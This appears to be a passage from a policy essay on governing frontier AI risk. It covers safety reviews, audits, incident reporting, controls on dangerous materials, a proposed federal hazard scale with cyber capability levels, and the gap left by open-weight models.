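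OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside customers can use it. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and it now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. The safety reviews cover dangers that arise before release, which a test of the finished product would miss. But OpenAI writes the requirements and decides whether it has met them.

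Companies' own rules have not been very thorough so far. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The grades cover only written policies, and a company's practices could be better or worse.

Outside auditors can check whether developers' practices match their documents. Brundage (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The paper proposes AI Assurance Levels to indicate how rigorous an audit was. The levels would range from a time-limited review of a system to continuous checks that could detect deception by the developer.

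It is unclear whether enough people can do this work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) criticizes a federal blueprint from OpenAI because its audits and evaluations of severe risks depend on methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Illinois will nevertheless require annual audits from 2028, according to Tam's legal overview, *United States*. Those are compliance audits, so a company could presumably pass by carefully following a weak plan.

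Auditors also depend on the companies they judge. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR as saying that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. An expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended in November that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. If companies can't choose their auditor, the auditor has less reason to please them. Assigning auditors would also help with benchmarks, because the testers would gain nothing from a low score.

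### Learning from incidents

Incident reports provide evidence that tests can't, because they describe what happened outside a planned evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues write that policymakers who act before they understand a new risk may entrench rules that don't work, but that people may get hurt if policymakers wait. California's SB 53 tries to solve this problem by requiring companies to share evidence now so that legislators can write better rules later.

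Faster reports would be more useful in an emergency. The California panel wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days. Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Reports written on such short deadlines will contain mistakes, so companies should be able to correct them without penalty.

Incident reports could also improve the tests. If models with modest scores kept appearing in serious cyber incidents, regulators would know that the threshold was too high or that the test measured the wrong skill. This works only when there are many incidents to learn from. In biology, the first clear report might describe an outbreak that was already spreading. For CBRN threats, reports of near misses, such as a company banning a user who repeatedly asked for help with a pathogen, are therefore more valuable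 than reports of completed attacks.

### Controls outside the model

Some of the best protection doesn't depend on identifying dangerous models. An attacker with perfect advice still needs materials or a vulnerable target, and governments can make both harder to find.

| Control | Domain it protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Biological | Suppliers that don't screen, and pathogens that attackers get elsewhere |
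| Controls on weapons chemicals and their ingredients | Chemical | Many ingredients have ordinary industrial uses |
| Licensing and tracking of strong radioactive sources | Radiological | Hospitals and industry keep sources in many places |
| Guarding and inspection of plutonium and enriched uranium | Nuclear | Theft, or a government that helps the attacker |
| Faster repair of software | Cyber | Old equipment and organizations with few technical staff |

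Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known threats and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this, but the rules vary between countries. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software missed some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening software therefore needs regular testing, as AI models do.

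Chemical controls have a longer history. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections. Nuclear material is easier to control than chemicals because few facilities can produce it. International inspectors also check that governments don't divert it to weapons. Public benchmarks are weakest for nuclear threats, but these controls provide some reassurance.

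Cyberattacks don't require anything equivalent to a controlled material, so defenders have to fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues, much as AISI does, that defenders have limited time to do this before attackers get similar models. The company wants governments to make developers, hosting companies and users secure the systems they control, and to deal with old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI would profit from selling models to defenders, but these repairs would be worth making even if defenders bought none.

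All these controls work regardless of which model the attacker uses, even one that nobody has tested. They also help against attackers who don't use AI. But each protects only one domain, so a government with good nuclear security may still have hospitals with unpatched computers.

### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, would combine several of these tools. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and other federal agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, to check that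 the safeguards match the hazard level.

The proposal draws on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. The Energy Department can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and physicists can estimate what would happen if it escaped, but AI has no comparable quantity. Biosafety levels are a better comparison because experts set them by considering how easily an organism spreads, how serious the disease is, whether treatments exist and what work the laboratory plans to do. An AI scale would need similar judgements about a model and the tools it can use.

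It would also need several tests of increasing difficulty in each domain. For cyber, a regulator could build a rough version today:

- **Level 1:** the model can do short hacking exercises.
- **Level 2:** it can take over a simulated company network with weak defences.
- **Level 3:** it can take over one with strong automated defences.
- **Level 4:** it can regularly break into the best-protected real products.

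Based on the published results, Claude Mythos Preview would reach at least Level 2 and GPT-6 Astra would reach Level 3. Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, which would be a reason to keep it below Level 4. There are hardly any public tests for radiological threats, so nobody could build a similar scale from them.

Testers would have to set the level with the model's safeguards switched off. Otherwise, a model with strong safeguards could be given a low level that allowed its developer to weaken them. The proposal's examiners would be well placed to run both this test and a separate test of the safeguards.

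Six months is probably long enough to define the levels but too short to build all the tests. AISI needed most of six months for the Zero Energy network alone, and DualChem took much longer to appear. The agencies could still publish the scale on time if they said which levels lacked a good test and used expert judgement for those.

Consistency between companies would be another problem, since examiners who work at one developer may come to see its practices as normal. To address this, a scenario by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, combines resident examiners, who follow a company's work from day to day, with a separate team of visiting specialists, who arrive 45 days before the company starts using a new model internally. Each specialist covers one type of risk and tests for it at every developer, so the team can tell whether two models deserve the same level. This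 would require more experts than the federal testing centre can currently afford.

### Which tool helps with which weakness?

| Weakness of benchmarks | Tool that best addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| There is no score until there is a model | Duties on large developers | Small developers |
| A written test doesn't show practical help | Human trials and expert probing | No comparable trial of expert teams |
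| Public tests barely cover radiological and nuclear threats | Classified tests and control of materials | Outsiders can't check the tests |
| The score ignores safeguards | Safety cases and separate safeguard tests | No agreed standard for "strong enough" |
| Developers may benefit from a low score | Auditors whom the state assigns | Too few qualified auditors |
| A score near the threshold is unreliable | Expert examination | Dangerous models that the first test cleared |
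| The score ignores attackers and victims | Risk models and incident reports | Little data outside cyber |
| Tests miss abilities that nobody expected | Open-ended expert probing and incident reports | No tool finds these reliably in advance |
| People alter open-weight models in private | No tool does this well | Controls outside the model limit some of the harm |

The last row is the most serious gap. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a study of how AI-enabled terrorism might happen, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that developers of closed models can make them very secure against consistent misuse by combining trained refusals, filters and monitoring of users. He expects most serious threats to come from closed models with poor safeguards and from open-weight models, which are hard to safeguard at all.

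Regulators can use audits and penalties for the first group. For open-weight models, they can require thorough tests before release and ask a developer to withhold the weights if the results are bad enough. Once the weights are public, an emergency shutdown order like the one the California panel recommends can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Defenders then have to rely on controls outside the model and on whatever preparations they had time to make.
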